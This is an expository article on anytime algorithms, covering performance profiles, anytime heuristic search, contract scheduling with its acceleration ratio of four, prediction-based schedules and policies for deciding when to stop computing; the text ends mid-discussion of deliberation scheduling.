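# Anytime algorithms: trading computation time for solution quality

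## What makes an algorithm anytime

An anytime algorithm improves its answer as it receives more computation time, so its user can trade time for quality. Most textbook algorithms run for as long as the problem requires, and a user who stops one halfway usually gets nothing. This makes them a poor fit for a robot, a medical monitoring system or a route planner, where the best possible answer may take longer to compute than anyone can wait. Researchers in artificial intelligence and real-time computing took up the problem in the late 1980s. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy of Brown University named the class in 1988, and researchers then developed theory for deciding how long such an algorithm should run and how to divide time among several of them.

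### The robot at the conveyor belt

Dean and Boddy, in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the idea with a stationary robot beside a moving conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, where someone puts down objects at irregular intervals. Once an object clears the partition, the robot must classify it and react before it reaches the end of the belt, in the simplest case by pressing a button that sends it to the right bin. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the time available keeps changing, because the belt may speed up, or several objects may arrive together and compete for one processor.

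A procedure with a single fixed running time can do badly when the time available varies. Suppose a classifier has two seconds for half the objects it must classify and six seconds for the other half. If it needs four seconds and is right 95% of the time, it can't finish the two-second objects, so it classifies only 47.5% of the total correctly. A classifier that needs two seconds and is right 70% of the time gets 70% of the total right, but leaves four seconds unused on half the objects. An anytime classifier that reaches 65% accuracy after two seconds and 93% after six averages 79%, even though it is less accurate than the two-second classifier on the two-second objects. Dean and Boddy conceded that fixed procedures are fine where the time available hardly varies and few events compete for attention, or where a near-optimal reaction takes little time compared with the average time available.

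Dean and Boddy wanted procedures with three properties. A scheduler must be able to suspend and resume the procedure with negligible overhead, the procedure must return an answer whenever it stops, and its answers must improve over time in some well-behaved way. Operating systems already suspended and resumed programs routinely, so Dean and Boddy treated only the last two properties as distinctive. They did not present the algorithms themselves as new. Numerical analysts had long used iterative approximation, and many heuristic searches fitted the description with little change. Later authors widened the term to include contract algorithms, which must know their running time in advance.

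### Parallel work

Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, had reached a similar position a year earlier through work on medical decision-making. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, he objected that complexity theory gives a computation full value if it finishes and none if it does not, when even a partly sorted file may be worth having. Horvitz wanted "flexible" inference, in which the value of the result should change continuously with the fraction of the full computing time a method receives, never fall as that fraction grows, and converge on the value of the complete solution. He also noted that methods that produce useful partial results typically take longer to reach the complete solution than methods that do not. In 1989 Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper gave a working example in *Bounded Conditioning*, a method that puts upper and lower bounds on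 a probability and tightens them steadily as it computes.

The third line of work came from engineers of hard real-time systems, in which a late result counts as a fault. In 1987 Liu, Lin and Natarajan, in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, described a "monotone process", whose intermediate result never loses accuracy as it runs. They gave its correctness as a function of time that is zero before some minimum time, never decreases after that, and reaches 1 when the process finishes normally. Their example was Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. Starting from a guess of 1 for the square root of 2, the method gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, so a scheduler that stops it after the second step has an answer within 0.003 of the true value. Their system, Concord, recorded each intermediate result with indicators of its error, so that the calling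 program could judge whether an unfinished answer was good enough. This approach is called imprecise computation. *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Lesser, 1993) describes it as dividing each task into a mandatory part that must run to the end and an optional part that refines the result. The mandatory part makes explicit that many anytime algorithms, despite the name, have nothing to return at first.

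### Performance profiles and quality

The main way to describe an anytime algorithm is by its performance profile, a function Q(t) that gives the expected quality of the answer after t units of computation. Researchers usually estimate it by running the algorithm on many problem instances and averaging the results. For a procedure with a fixed running time, Q(t) is zero until the procedure finishes, then jumps to a constant value. Dean and Boddy also considered profiles that rise linearly, profiles that rise linearly up to a ceiling, and profiles with diminishing returns, whose slope never increases.

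The measure of quality depends on the problem. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) distinguishes three measures. Certainty is the degree of confidence that the answer is correct. It increases with each round of the Miller–Rabin test, a randomised test for prime numbers, because each round cuts the chance of wrongly passing a composite number by a factor of at least four. Accuracy is closeness to the exact answer, as with Newton's method. Specificity is the level of detail. The answer is correct from the start but coarse, like a travel plan that first names the cities and later the trains. Zilberstein thought a single measure for all anytime algorithms would simplify their control, but judged it impractical because different algorithms approach the exact result in different ways.

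### Seven desirable properties

A later survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996), lists seven desirable properties of anytime algorithms. The first two, measurable quality and recognisable quality, are easy to confuse. Quality is measurable if someone can determine exactly how good an answer is, even if this happens after the run and takes a long time. It is recognisable if the algorithm can determine this with little computation while it runs. For example, the quality of a route planner's answer could be the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the planner's route. A researcher can solve a set of test problems to optimality overnight and then score every intermediate route, so quality is measurable. But a planner in use on the road doesn't know the length of the shortest route, so it can't calculate the ratio and quality is not recognisable.

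The distinction matters for the third property, monotonicity, which requires that quality never fall as time passes. Many algorithms don't meet this requirement on their own, since their tenth answer may be worse than their ninth. The usual remedy is to store the best answer so far and return that instead of the latest one. In Concord, for example, the supervising process recorded a new result only when the error indicators had improved. This requires a way to tell which of two answers is better. Recognisable quality provides one, though a reliable ranking is enough. Routes can be ranked by length even when nobody knows the optimum. The conveyor-belt robot may have neither. If its classifier outputs "bolt" after two seconds and "screw" after three, the labels alone don't show which is right, and a confidence score helps only as far as it is trustworthy. Without a way to compare answers, the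 robot can't identify the best one so far, and the designer can only hope that later answers are better on average.

The other four properties are simpler. Consistency means that quality closely tracks computation time and varies little between runs, so a profile measured in the laboratory predicts the next run. Diminishing returns means that the big improvements come early. Interruptibility and preemptability restate Dean and Boddy's requirements that an algorithm give an answer whenever it is stopped and that it can be suspended with little overhead. All seven properties are desirable, but an algorithm can be useful without having every one.

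### Shortening a salesman's tour

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Garvey and Lesser give a simple anytime algorithm for it, taken from Zilberstein's work. The algorithm quickly builds an initial tour and registers it as the current answer. It then repeatedly picks two edges of the tour at random and, if exchanging them would shorten the tour, makes the exchange and registers the new tour.

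To see the exchange, let the tour run from city a directly to b, and later from c directly to d. The algorithm considers removing those two edges and joining a to c and b to d instead, which reverses the stretch between b and c. The change in length is

Δ = d(a,c) + d(b,d) − d(a,b) − d(c,d),

where d is the distance between two cities, and the algorithm accepts the exchange when Δ is negative. Four distances settle the matter however many cities there are. Put four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and start with a tour that uses both diagonals and two opposite sides. Its length is 2 + 2√2, about 4.83. Exchanging the diagonals for the other two sides gives Δ = 2 − 2√2, about −0.83, and the tour drops to 4, the optimum.

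Zilberstein measured the profile on random 50-city problems, stopping runs at random times and scoring each by the fraction by which it had shortened the initial tour. The mean score, calculated from the table of probabilities that Garvey and Lesser reproduce, is about 0.12 after 0.2 units of time, 0.34 after 1.0 and 0.49 after 2.4. Returns clearly diminish, as the first 0.2 units add nearly as much to the mean score as the last 1.4. Individual runs vary around these means, which limits consistency. After 1.0 units, the scores range from roughly 0.2 to 0.45.

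This score is recognisable, since the algorithm can compute it from the two tour lengths. But a worse starting tour improves the score of the same final tour, and the score doesn't measure how far that tour is from the optimum. A 50-city tour allows 1,175 exchanges of this kind. Once none of them shortens the tour, the algorithm cannot improve it further, even if a better tour exists, so it doesn't meet Horvitz's condition of convergence.

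### Anytime A*

A* search, the standard method for finding a lowest-cost path through a network, can be made to converge on an optimal solution and to report how far it still is from one. A* keeps a list of open points, which it has reached but not yet explored. For each open point n, it adds the cost g(n) of the best path found so far to an estimate h(n) of the remaining cost, and it explores the point with the lowest sum next. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete path that A* selects is optimal, but finding it can take a very long time.

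Weighted A* ranks points by g(n) + w·h(n) instead, with w greater than 1. The extra weight on h(n) favours points that seem close to the goal, so the search usually finds a path much sooner. That path costs at most w times the optimum C*. Until the search ends, some point n on an optimal path is still open with its cheapest g(n), and its score satisfies g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w·C*. A complete path's score is its cost, since nothing remains to be estimated. Because the search takes the lowest score first, it cannot select a path that costs more than w·C*. With w = 3 and an optimum of 40, the first path costs no more than 120. A lower w gives a tighter guarantee and usually a better path, but the search usually takes longer.

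In *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2007), Hansen and Zhou observed that there is no reason to stop at the first path. Their algorithm continues with the same weight w, discards any point whose unweighted sum g + h is no lower than the cost of the best path so far, and proves that path optimal when no open points remain. It also makes the quality of the best path recognisable during the search, because the lowest g + h among the open points is a lower bound on the optimum. If the best path costs 60 and the bound is 48, the path costs at most 60/48 = 1.25 times the optimum, even though the optimum itself is unknown. This ratio is always tighter than w.

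### Continuing, repairing or restarting

Hansen and Zhou's method is "continuing" search. "Repairing" search lowers w after each solution and reuses the earlier work. When it finds a better path to a point it has already explored, it waits until the next round to explore that point again. The best-known example is Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*), which Maxim Likhachev, Geoff Gordon and Sebastian Thrun developed for robot path planning. "Restarting" search lowers w and starts over, keeping only stored estimates and the best known paths.

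Thayer and Ruml (2010), in *Anytime Heuristic Search: Frameworks and Algorithms*, compared the three on eight benchmarks, including sliding-tile and pancake puzzles, grid maps, robot navigation, salesman tours and a vacuum-cleaning robot. They combined each framework with several underlying searches, which differ in how they choose the next point to explore. Quality was the cost of the best solution that any algorithm found, divided by the cost of the current one. They condensed each run into the area under its quality curve over 300 seconds, so that a perfect score is 300. These are the rounded scores on grid maps where the cost of a move varies with position:

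| Underlying search | Continuing | Restarting | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A* | 263 | 288 | 299 |
| A*ε | 227 | 220 | 261 |
| Revised dynamically weighted A* | 11 | 287 | 298 |
| Clamped adaptive search | 280 | 264 | 298 |
| Explicit estimation search | 228 | 296 | 297 |

The repairing framework scores best in every row of the table. The choice of framework also matters more than the speed of the underlying searches would suggest. Clamped adaptive search took about 67 to 86 times as long as explicit estimation search when each ran on its own with a loose quality bound, but inside the repairing framework their scores differ by only about one point. Thayer and Ruml reported a similar ordering on their other benchmarks and concluded that repairing is the strongest framework overall.

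There are reasons to be cautious about "in general". Grid maps have many routes to the same point, and repairing handles that situation well. Restarting is meant to help when an inflated estimate has led the search into a poor region, a problem Thayer and Ruml saw in only one of their benchmarks. Hansen and Zhou had also found cases where continuing the search beat repairing it. On eight planning problems, ARA* matched their continuing search on five and did worse on three, and on the eight-tile puzzle with a starting weight of 3 it took seven times as long. They argued that setting points aside blocks every improvement that runs through them, which hurts when good solutions are sparse. Thayer and Ruml replied that Hansen and Zhou had lowered the weights differently from the original ARA*. That may account for part of the gap, but it does not address the argument about sparse solutions.

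Later work supports the narrower reading. Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023), in *Rectangle Search*, built an anytime algorithm from beam search, which explores a limited number of points at each depth, and let the beam grow wider and deeper as time passed. They tested it on seven domains with a limit of five minutes, against three configurations of ARA* and Anytime EES, a 2012 algorithm that had already outperformed ARA*. Rectangle search did best on sliding tiles, on blocks-stacking problems and, with a setting that favours depth, on pancakes and the harder vacuum problems. ARA* kept its lead in grid pathfinding and a platform game. The difference lies in the traps that the estimate h sets. If h lures the search into one huge dead end, a best-first search such as ARA* must explore nearly all of it before leaving, while rectangle search keeps reconsidering its early choices and gets out.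 On a map of many small rooms that same habit wastes effort on rooms near the start. An earlier variant from the same group, which Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, in *Triangle Search*, tested on four domains, also won on tiles and blocks but was slow to find any solution at all in the simpler vacuum problems. So repairing looks like the best default for extending a best-first search, particularly on maps, but best-first search is often the wrong thing to extend. (Lemons and colleagues did not rerun the contest between the three frameworks.)

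### Neighbouring kinds of algorithm

Dean and Boddy distinguish anytime algorithms from three older classes that relax the demand for a guaranteed exact answer in guaranteed time. None of the three is required to give better answers when it has more time. An approximation algorithm returns an answer within a fixed factor of the optimum in polynomial time. For example, Christofides' algorithm finds a travelling salesman tour at most 1.5 times the shortest when distances obey the triangle inequality, but extra time after it finishes does not improve the tour. Weighted A* that stops at its first path gives a similar guarantee without the polynomial time limit, and it becomes anytime only if it keeps searching for better paths. A Monte Carlo algorithm finishes in polynomial time with an answer that is probably correct. A Las Vegas algorithm is always correct and probably finishes in polynomial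 time, but a user who stops it early may have no answer.

Online algorithms also differ from anytime algorithms, despite the similar name. An online algorithm receives its input piece by piece and must make irrevocable decisions before seeing the rest. For example, a skier must choose each morning whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the snow will last, and more computing time would not provide that information.

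Monte Carlo estimation is a borderline case. A program that estimates an average by random sampling has a typical error of σ/√n after n samples, where σ is the spread of the individual values, so 100 samples give an error of about σ/10 and 10,000 samples about σ/100. It always has an estimate ready, and Zilberstein counted Monte Carlo methods among the techniques that yield useful anytime algorithms. Horvitz was more guarded, noting that the simulation methods of 1987 converged intolerably slowly on many realistic problems. The expected error falls with every sample, but the next sample can move the estimate further from the truth. The program cannot prevent this by keeping its best estimate so far, because it has no way to identify which one that was. Whether such a program counts as anytime depends on whether "well-behaved improvement" has to hold in each run or only on average.

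## Known and unknown deadlines: contract and interruptible algorithms

A user can stop the tour-shortening algorithm or an anytime A* search at any moment once it has a first answer. Other algorithms also give better answers with more time, but only if they receive the deadline at the start. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms. A user can stop an interruptible algorithm without warning and still get an answer of the expected quality. A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input and returns an answer of the expected quality when that time ends. If someone stops it sooner, it may return nothing useful.

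Every interruptible algorithm is also a contract algorithm, because a user who knows the deadline can stop it then, but the reverse is not true. One contract algorithm is Richard Korf's Real-Time A* (RTA*), a search method for agents that must start moving before they have found a complete path. Before each move, it looks ahead to a depth that depends on the time available, estimates the remaining cost from each position at that depth, and picks the move with the lowest total cost. Suppose every position allows four moves and there is time to look eight moves ahead, which means examining 4⁸ = 65,536 final positions. If the search works through the four first moves in order and someone stops it halfway, it has examined two of them thoroughly and the other two not at all, and the best move may be one of the two it missed. If the deadline had been set at the halfway point from the start, the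 search would have looked only seven moves ahead and compared all four first moves.

*Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives another example, approximation by dynamic programming. The algorithm fills in a table of partial results, and the answer may be useless until the important entries are there. Contract algorithms are still attractive. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, consider them more intuitive to design and easier to maintain, and López-Ortiz and colleagues add that guarantees about them are easier to prove. A general way of making them interruptible would therefore be useful.

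### The doubling schedule

Russell and Zilberstein's method works for any contract algorithm. It runs the algorithm for 1 unit of time, then starts it again with 2 units, then 4, then 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the result of the last completed run. The runs end at times 1, 3, 7, 15, etc., and the worst moment for an interruption is just before one of them ends.

| Current run | Ends at | Longest completed run just before | Elapsed time divided by that run |
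|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

Just before time 15, the algorithm has used nearly 8 units on a run that has produced nothing yet and 3 units on two short runs whose results are now obsolete. The best available result comes from the run of length 4. In general, the run of length 2ᵏ ends at 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Just before then, the ratio of elapsed time to the length of the longest finished run is close to 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 4 as k grows but never reaches it.

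This worst-case ratio of elapsed time to the longest completed run is the schedule's acceleration ratio. The definition ignores interruptions before the first run ends, since no schedule has produced an answer by then. The doubling schedule has a ratio of 4, so on a processor four times as fast, it always does at least as well as a contract algorithm that knew the deadline. The loss in quality may be much smaller than this fourfold loss in time. For example, a search with four moves per position loses one level of depth when given a quarter of the time.

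### Why no schedule beats four

Suppose each run is c times as long as the one before. The run of length cᵏ ends at 1 + c + … + cᵏ = (cᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(c − 1), and just before then the longest completed run is cᵏ⁻¹. As k grows, the ratio between them approaches

c²/(c − 1) = (c − 1) + 2 + 1/(c − 1).

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, with equality only when the number is 1, so the minimum is 4, at c = 2. Growth factors of 3 and 1.5 both give 4.5. In the worst case, a factor of 3 wastes two thirds of the elapsed time on an unfinished run. A factor of 1.5 wastes only a third that way, but another 44% goes to runs that later ones have made obsolete.

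This leaves open whether an irregular schedule could do better. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no irregular schedule can do better on a single processor. The following argument simplifies a later proof by Bernstein and colleagues, which covers any number of processors.

Let S(k) be the time at which the k-th run ends. A run no longer than an earlier one adds nothing, so assume that the lengths increase. Then just before S(k+1) the longest completed run is the k-th, whose length is S(k) − S(k−1). If the schedule has acceleration ratio R, it follows that

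S(k+1) ≤ R · (S(k) − S(k−1)).

The ratio S(k+1)/S(k), written p(k), is the factor by which elapsed time grows from the end of one run to the end of the next. Dividing both sides by S(k) gives p(k) ≤ R · (1 − 1/p(k−1)). Because (p − 2)² is never negative, 1 − 1/p ≤ p/4 for any positive p, so p(k) ≤ (R/4) · p(k−1). If R is less than 4, the growth factor shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with every run and must eventually drop below 1. A run would then end before the previous one did, which is impossible.

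The failure can take a long time to appear. Suppose a designer aims for a ratio of 3.9 and makes every run as long as that target permits. The runs last 1, 2.9, 7.4, 17.6 and so on, and the eighteenth is the first that would have to be shorter than the one before it, after about 145,000 units of time have passed. A designer who knows an upper limit on the deadline can therefore do slightly better than 4, but the gain is hardly worth the effort.

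### More processors and more problems

Bernstein and colleagues found the best schedule for m processors that run separate contracts side by side. The processors take the runs in turn, each run is (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before, and the acceleration ratio is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m.

This gives a ratio of 4 for one processor, about 2.60 for two, 2.12 for three and 1.40 for ten. With two processors, the first does runs of 1, 3, 9 and 27 time units while the second does runs of 1.73, 5.20 and 15.6. Just before the run of 27 ends, at time 40, the longest completed run is 15.6, so the ratio is 2.57. Extra processors reduce the delay but increase the total computation. For each unit of the longest completed run, one processor can use up to 4 units of processor time, two can use up to 5.2 and ten can use up to 14.

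A system may also have to work on n problems at once, using m processors, without knowing which problem the user will ask about. The best ratio is then (n/m) · ((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m), which is 6.75 for two problems on one processor. In *Contract Algorithms and Robots on Rays*, Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein (2003) gave a schedule that achieves this ratio, but they proved it optimal only among schedules that take the problems and processors in strict rotation and keep lengthening the runs. López-Ortiz and colleagues proved it optimal without that restriction.

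Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018), in *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*, objected that this comparison is unfair when the user needs answers to all the problems, because the ideal algorithm in the definition spends all its time on one. If the ideal algorithm must instead divide the processor equally among the problems, the ratio for two problems falls from 6.75 to 3.375, and the ratio approaches e, about 2.72, as the number of problems grows. The very large ratios for many problems therefore come mostly from an unrealistic standard of comparison.

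### Searching a line

The same arithmetic appears in an older puzzle. A searcher on an infinite line must find a target at an unknown distance to the left or right. The searcher walks 1 unit to the right and returns, walks 2 units to the left and returns, then 4 to the right, and so on. The worst place for the target is just beyond a turning point. If it lies just past 4 on the right, the searcher turns back just short of it, goes 8 units to the left, and returns before reaching it. The total walk is 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) + 4 = 34 units, or 8.5 times the distance to the target.

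The sum in brackets, divided by 4, is the 3.75 from the table above. The searcher walks each earlier distance out and back but the last one only once, so a schedule with acceleration ratio r corresponds to a search with ratio 1 + 2r. For doubling, the search ratio is 9. Angelopoulos and Simon (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings*, trace that value to a 1970 paper by Anatole Beck and Donald Newman, almost thirty years before the scheduling proof. No deterministic search does better, but randomising can lower the expected ratio to about 4.6.

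Online bidding is even closer to contract scheduling. A bidder makes rising bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, and pays the sum of all the bids. As before, doubling gives the best deterministic ratio, 4. Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* that randomisation lowers this ratio to e. The bidder multiplies each bid by e instead of 2 and chooses the starting point at random. This also helps a contract schedule if the deadline does not depend on the random choice. The ratio then averages e at any given deadline, although an unlucky draw can raise it to 4.3.

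### What the factor of four assumes

The theorem assumes that each run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that some algorithms can save information from one run to speed up the next. Repairing search does something similar when it lowers its weight and keeps its earlier work. The more a method can reuse, the less the factor of four applies to it. López-Ortiz and colleagues also rule out pausing a run and resuming it later, and the theory assumes that a run lasts exactly as long as its contract. A depth-limited search may finish far sooner than its worst-case bound, leaving unplanned time in the schedule.

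The guarantee also assumes that quality never falls with more time, so a run of 8 units is at least as good as a run of 4 on the same problem. When quality can fall, the guarantee holds only if the system can identify its best answer, which the conveyor-belt robot may not be able to do.

The ratio also has to hold for every possible profile and every deadline, and many profiles allow a lower one. A search with four moves per position gains nothing until it has time for another full level, so its natural schedule is to search to depth 1, then 2, then 3. All the shallower searches together take about a third as long as the last one, so the schedule takes only about a third longer to reach each depth than searching to that depth directly. The ratio is often lower for the actual deadline as well. Under doubling, it is about 2 just after a run ends and climbs to about 4 just before the next run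 ends. If the interruption is equally likely at any moment in between, the average is 3.

### Aiming at a predicted deadline

Often the deadline is partly known. For example, a hospital may expect to consult a diagnostic system shortly before a scheduled operation. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, showed how to use such a prediction without giving up the worst-case guarantee. They scale the whole doubling schedule so that one run ends exactly at the predicted time. If the prediction is 100, the last run before it has length 50, the one before that 25, and so on back to a negligibly short first run. The longest run completed by time 100 is therefore 50, a ratio of 2. With an ordinary schedule of 1, 2, 4 and so on, it would be only 32, a ratio of about 3.1. Run lengths still double in the scaled schedule, so its worst-case ratio remains 4.

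A designer who accepts a worse guarantee can gain more from a correct prediction. With a growth factor of c, the ratio is c/(c − 1) at the predicted time and, as before, c²/(c − 1) in the worst case. Tripling therefore gives 1.5 at the predicted time and 4.5 in the worst case, compared with 2 and 4 for doubling. Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that no deterministic schedule achieves a better tradeoff.

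The gain depends on perfect timing. If the interruption comes at 99 instead of 100, the run of 50 has not finished, so the system must return the result of the run of 25 and the ratio jumps from 2 to 3.96. A late interruption does little harm, since at 101 the ratio is only 2.02. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) proved that every schedule that achieves both 2 and 4 has this problem, however small the error. They concluded that a single prediction brings no improvement in any practical situation. That seems too strong for cases where the interruption never comes earlier than predicted, but systems can't generally rely on that.

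The simplest remedy is to schedule a run to end before the predicted interruption. If the prediction is 100, a run of 45 can end at 90. The ratio is then 2.22 at time 100 and 2.44 at time 110, and the system can tolerate an interruption up to 10% early. An interruption at 89 still brings the ratio back to nearly 4. A wider margin protects against more errors but gives up part of the benefit when the prediction is right. Angelopoulos and Kamali showed that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable when there is no limit on the possible error.

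### Predictions that admit uncertainty

In 1999, Zilberstein and colleagues considered deadlines with a known probability distribution. Using that distribution and the algorithm's performance profile, they could choose run lengths to maximise the expected quality of the answer. This method has no worst-case guarantee, so it depends on the distribution being accurate.

Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues kept the worst-case guarantee of 4 and used the deadline's distribution to choose among doubling schedules. They prepared several schedules with different starting lengths, such as 1, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.59, and selected the one with the longest expected completed run. They measured performance as the expected deadline divided by that expected length. With enough candidates, this ratio is never worse than 4 ln 2, about 2.77, and for some distributions no schedule with a worst-case ratio of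 4 can do better. In a test with deadlines that varied by about 5% around their mean, four candidates gave a ratio of 2.51.

They also proved that, for the hardest distributions, a small error in the distribution worsens the result only slightly. These distributions spread the deadline over a long interval, so no single moment matters much. This result doesn't extend to all distributions, because one that puts all its weight on a single moment is a point prediction and has the same weakness.

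If the prediction is instead a list of k possible deadlines, the best guarantee across the list is 2^(2 − 1/k). This is 2 for one candidate, 2.83 for two and 3.73 for ten, so a long list is only slightly better than no prediction.

Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, considered the whole range of possible prediction errors. One of their measures compares a schedule with an ideal one that knows the deadline but must also keep its worst-case ratio at 4, and the designer can give more weight to the errors that matter most. Another averages over the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth, so a cautious user can demand more protection. In their experiments, schedules that optimise these measures performed better than those that aim exactly at the prediction or leave a fixed margin.

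Randomisation can help here too, at least in online bidding. Angelopoulos and Simon found a randomised strategy with an expected ratio of about 1.72 when the prediction is right and at most 4 otherwise. The best deterministic strategy has ratios of 2 and 4 in the same cases. They expected the advantage of randomisation to shrink quickly as the permitted worst-case ratio rises. Degryse and colleagues have since found the optimal randomised strategy for nearly the whole range. At a worst-case ratio of 4, their formula gives about 1.20 for a correct prediction, compared with 1.72 for the earlier strategy.

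Angelopoulos and Simon also dealt with predictions that change during execution. If the predicted deadline moves later just after a run ends, for example, their method keeps the completed runs and recalculates the remaining ones, choosing the best schedule for the new prediction that still meets the original worst-case ratio. It can repeat this with each new prediction.

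## Deciding how long to compute

Contract schedules deal with deadlines that someone else sets. Often there is no deadline, but delay still makes the outcome worse, as when a delivery robot that plans for another second arrives a second later. The system must then choose when to stop. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, trace this problem to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1958 that the aim should be the best decision after accounting for the resources used to compute it.

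### Stopping when more time no longer pays

Suppose an algorithm's answer is worth 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) after t seconds, and each second of delay costs 5. The utility of stopping at time t is

U(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) − 5t.

The slope of this function is 50e^(−0.5t) − 5, the rate at which the answer improves minus the utility lost per second of delay. It reaches zero when e^(−0.5t) = 0.1, so the best stopping time is 2 ln 10, about 4.6 seconds. The answer is then worth 90 and the utility is 67. Stopping after 2 seconds gives a utility of 53, and stopping after 8 gives 58. If each second of delay reduced utility by 10 instead of 5, the best time would fall to 3.2 seconds, with an answer worth 80.

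The value of computation is the expected gain in utility from computing further, minus the utility lost to delay. Horvitz's rule is to stop once this value is no longer positive. Calculating it exactly is hard, because the benefit of continuing now depends on all later decisions about whether to continue. Many systems therefore use a "myopic" estimate, which considers only one more step. With steps of one second, the fifth second in the example improves the answer by 5.3, which is more than the 5 lost to delay, but the sixth would improve it by only 3.2. The myopic rule therefore stops after 5 seconds with a utility of 66.8, almost the maximum.

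Hansen and Zilberstein proved that the myopic rule is optimal if evaluating it takes negligible time and if, once another step isn't worthwhile, no later step at the same or higher quality is worthwhile either. The second condition holds when returns diminish as quality rises and each further second of delay reduces the solution's value by at least as much as the one before. Both requirements are plausible, but either can fail. For example, a fixed penalty for missing a noon deadline violates the delay requirement. The minute that crosses noon may not improve the solution enough to justify the penalty, even though running for twenty more minutes would.

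The assumption of diminishing returns fails badly for an algorithm that produces nothing useful for 10 seconds and then an answer worth 100. If each second of delay still reduces utility by 5, the myopic rule stops immediately with a utility of 0, because the first second brings no improvement. Waiting would have given 100 − 50 = 50. Looking five seconds ahead doesn't help, because the answer doesn't improve in that time either. Horvitz and John Breese found a milder form of this problem in bounded conditioning, whose expected improvement can be flat in the near term and substantial later.

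### Monitoring policies

Hansen and Zilberstein's remedy has two parts. The first is a dynamic performance profile, which gives the probability of moving from one quality level to another in a given amount of additional time. An ordinary profile predicts quality from total running time alone, so it can't take account of a run that is going unusually well or badly. The second part is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last permitted step. At each combination of quality q and time t, it compares the utility of stopping with the expected value of continuing:

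V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }.

The sum runs over every quality level q′ that the next step might reach. The result is a table that specifies whether the system should continue or stop in each situation.

A small example shows how the table works. An algorithm starts with no answer, worth 0. Each step gives it an even chance of moving up one level, first to a rough answer worth 10 and then to a good one worth 100. Each step carries a penalty of 10, and the algorithm must stop after four steps. Each cell below gives the best decision and the expected worth of the final answer minus the penalties for any further steps.

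| Current answer | At the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | continue, 39.4 | continue, 27.5 | continue, 12.5 | stop, 0 |
| Rough | | continue, 71.3 | continue, 62.5 | continue, 45 |
| Good | | | stop, 100 | stop, 100 |

With a rough answer after three steps, the last step has an even chance of ending at 100 or 10. The average is 55, or 45 after deducting 10 for the step, so the policy continues. With no answer after three steps, the last step has only an even chance of gaining 10, which doesn't justify the deduction, so the policy stops. With no answer after two steps, the policy continues, because a rough answer after the third step would be worth 45 instead of 10. The myopic rule doesn't count this later improvement, so it stops at the start with no answer. The policy yields 39.4 on average, compared with 31.3 for always running all four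 steps, the best plan without monitoring.

Checking progress may lower the net value of a run. Hansen and Zilberstein extended the method so that each decision specifies how long to run next and whether to check or stop at the end of that run. In the example, a check after the first step is useless because the policy continues whatever the check shows. If each check lowers the net value by 1, the best plan is to check after the second step and, unless the answer is already good, again after the third. If each check lowers it by 4, a single check after the third step is best, and if the reduction is above about 5.6, it is better not to check at all.

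The method is optimal if future progress depends only on current quality and not on how the run reached it. It also needs recognisable quality, in a measure that indicates how much improvement remains. Tour length is a poor measure because a tour of length 250 may be optimal for one set of cities and terrible for another. An error bound, like the one anytime A* provides, is often better.

### Dividing time among several problems

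When several problems compete for one processor, time spent on one is lost to the others. Dean and Boddy called dividing time among the problems "deliberation scheduling". If two problems share a deadline, the best division gives each unit of time to the problem that would gain most from it. Suppose 6 units are available, the first problem's answer is worth 1 − e^(−t) after t units, and the second's is worth 2(1 − e^(−t/2)). Their slopes are e^(−t) and e^(−t/2), which are equal when the second problem has received twice as much time as the first. The first therefore gets 2 units and the second 4, for a total value of 2.59, compared with 2.50 for an equal split.

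When deadlines differ, this greedy procedure allocates time poorly if it works forward from the present. Suppose the first problem is due after 1 unit and the second after 6. Both slopes are 1 at the start, and a forward procedure that keeps them equal gives the first problem only a third of a unit of processor time before its deadline, for a total of 2.17. But the second problem gets all of the 5 units after that deadline, so it needs hardly any time before it.

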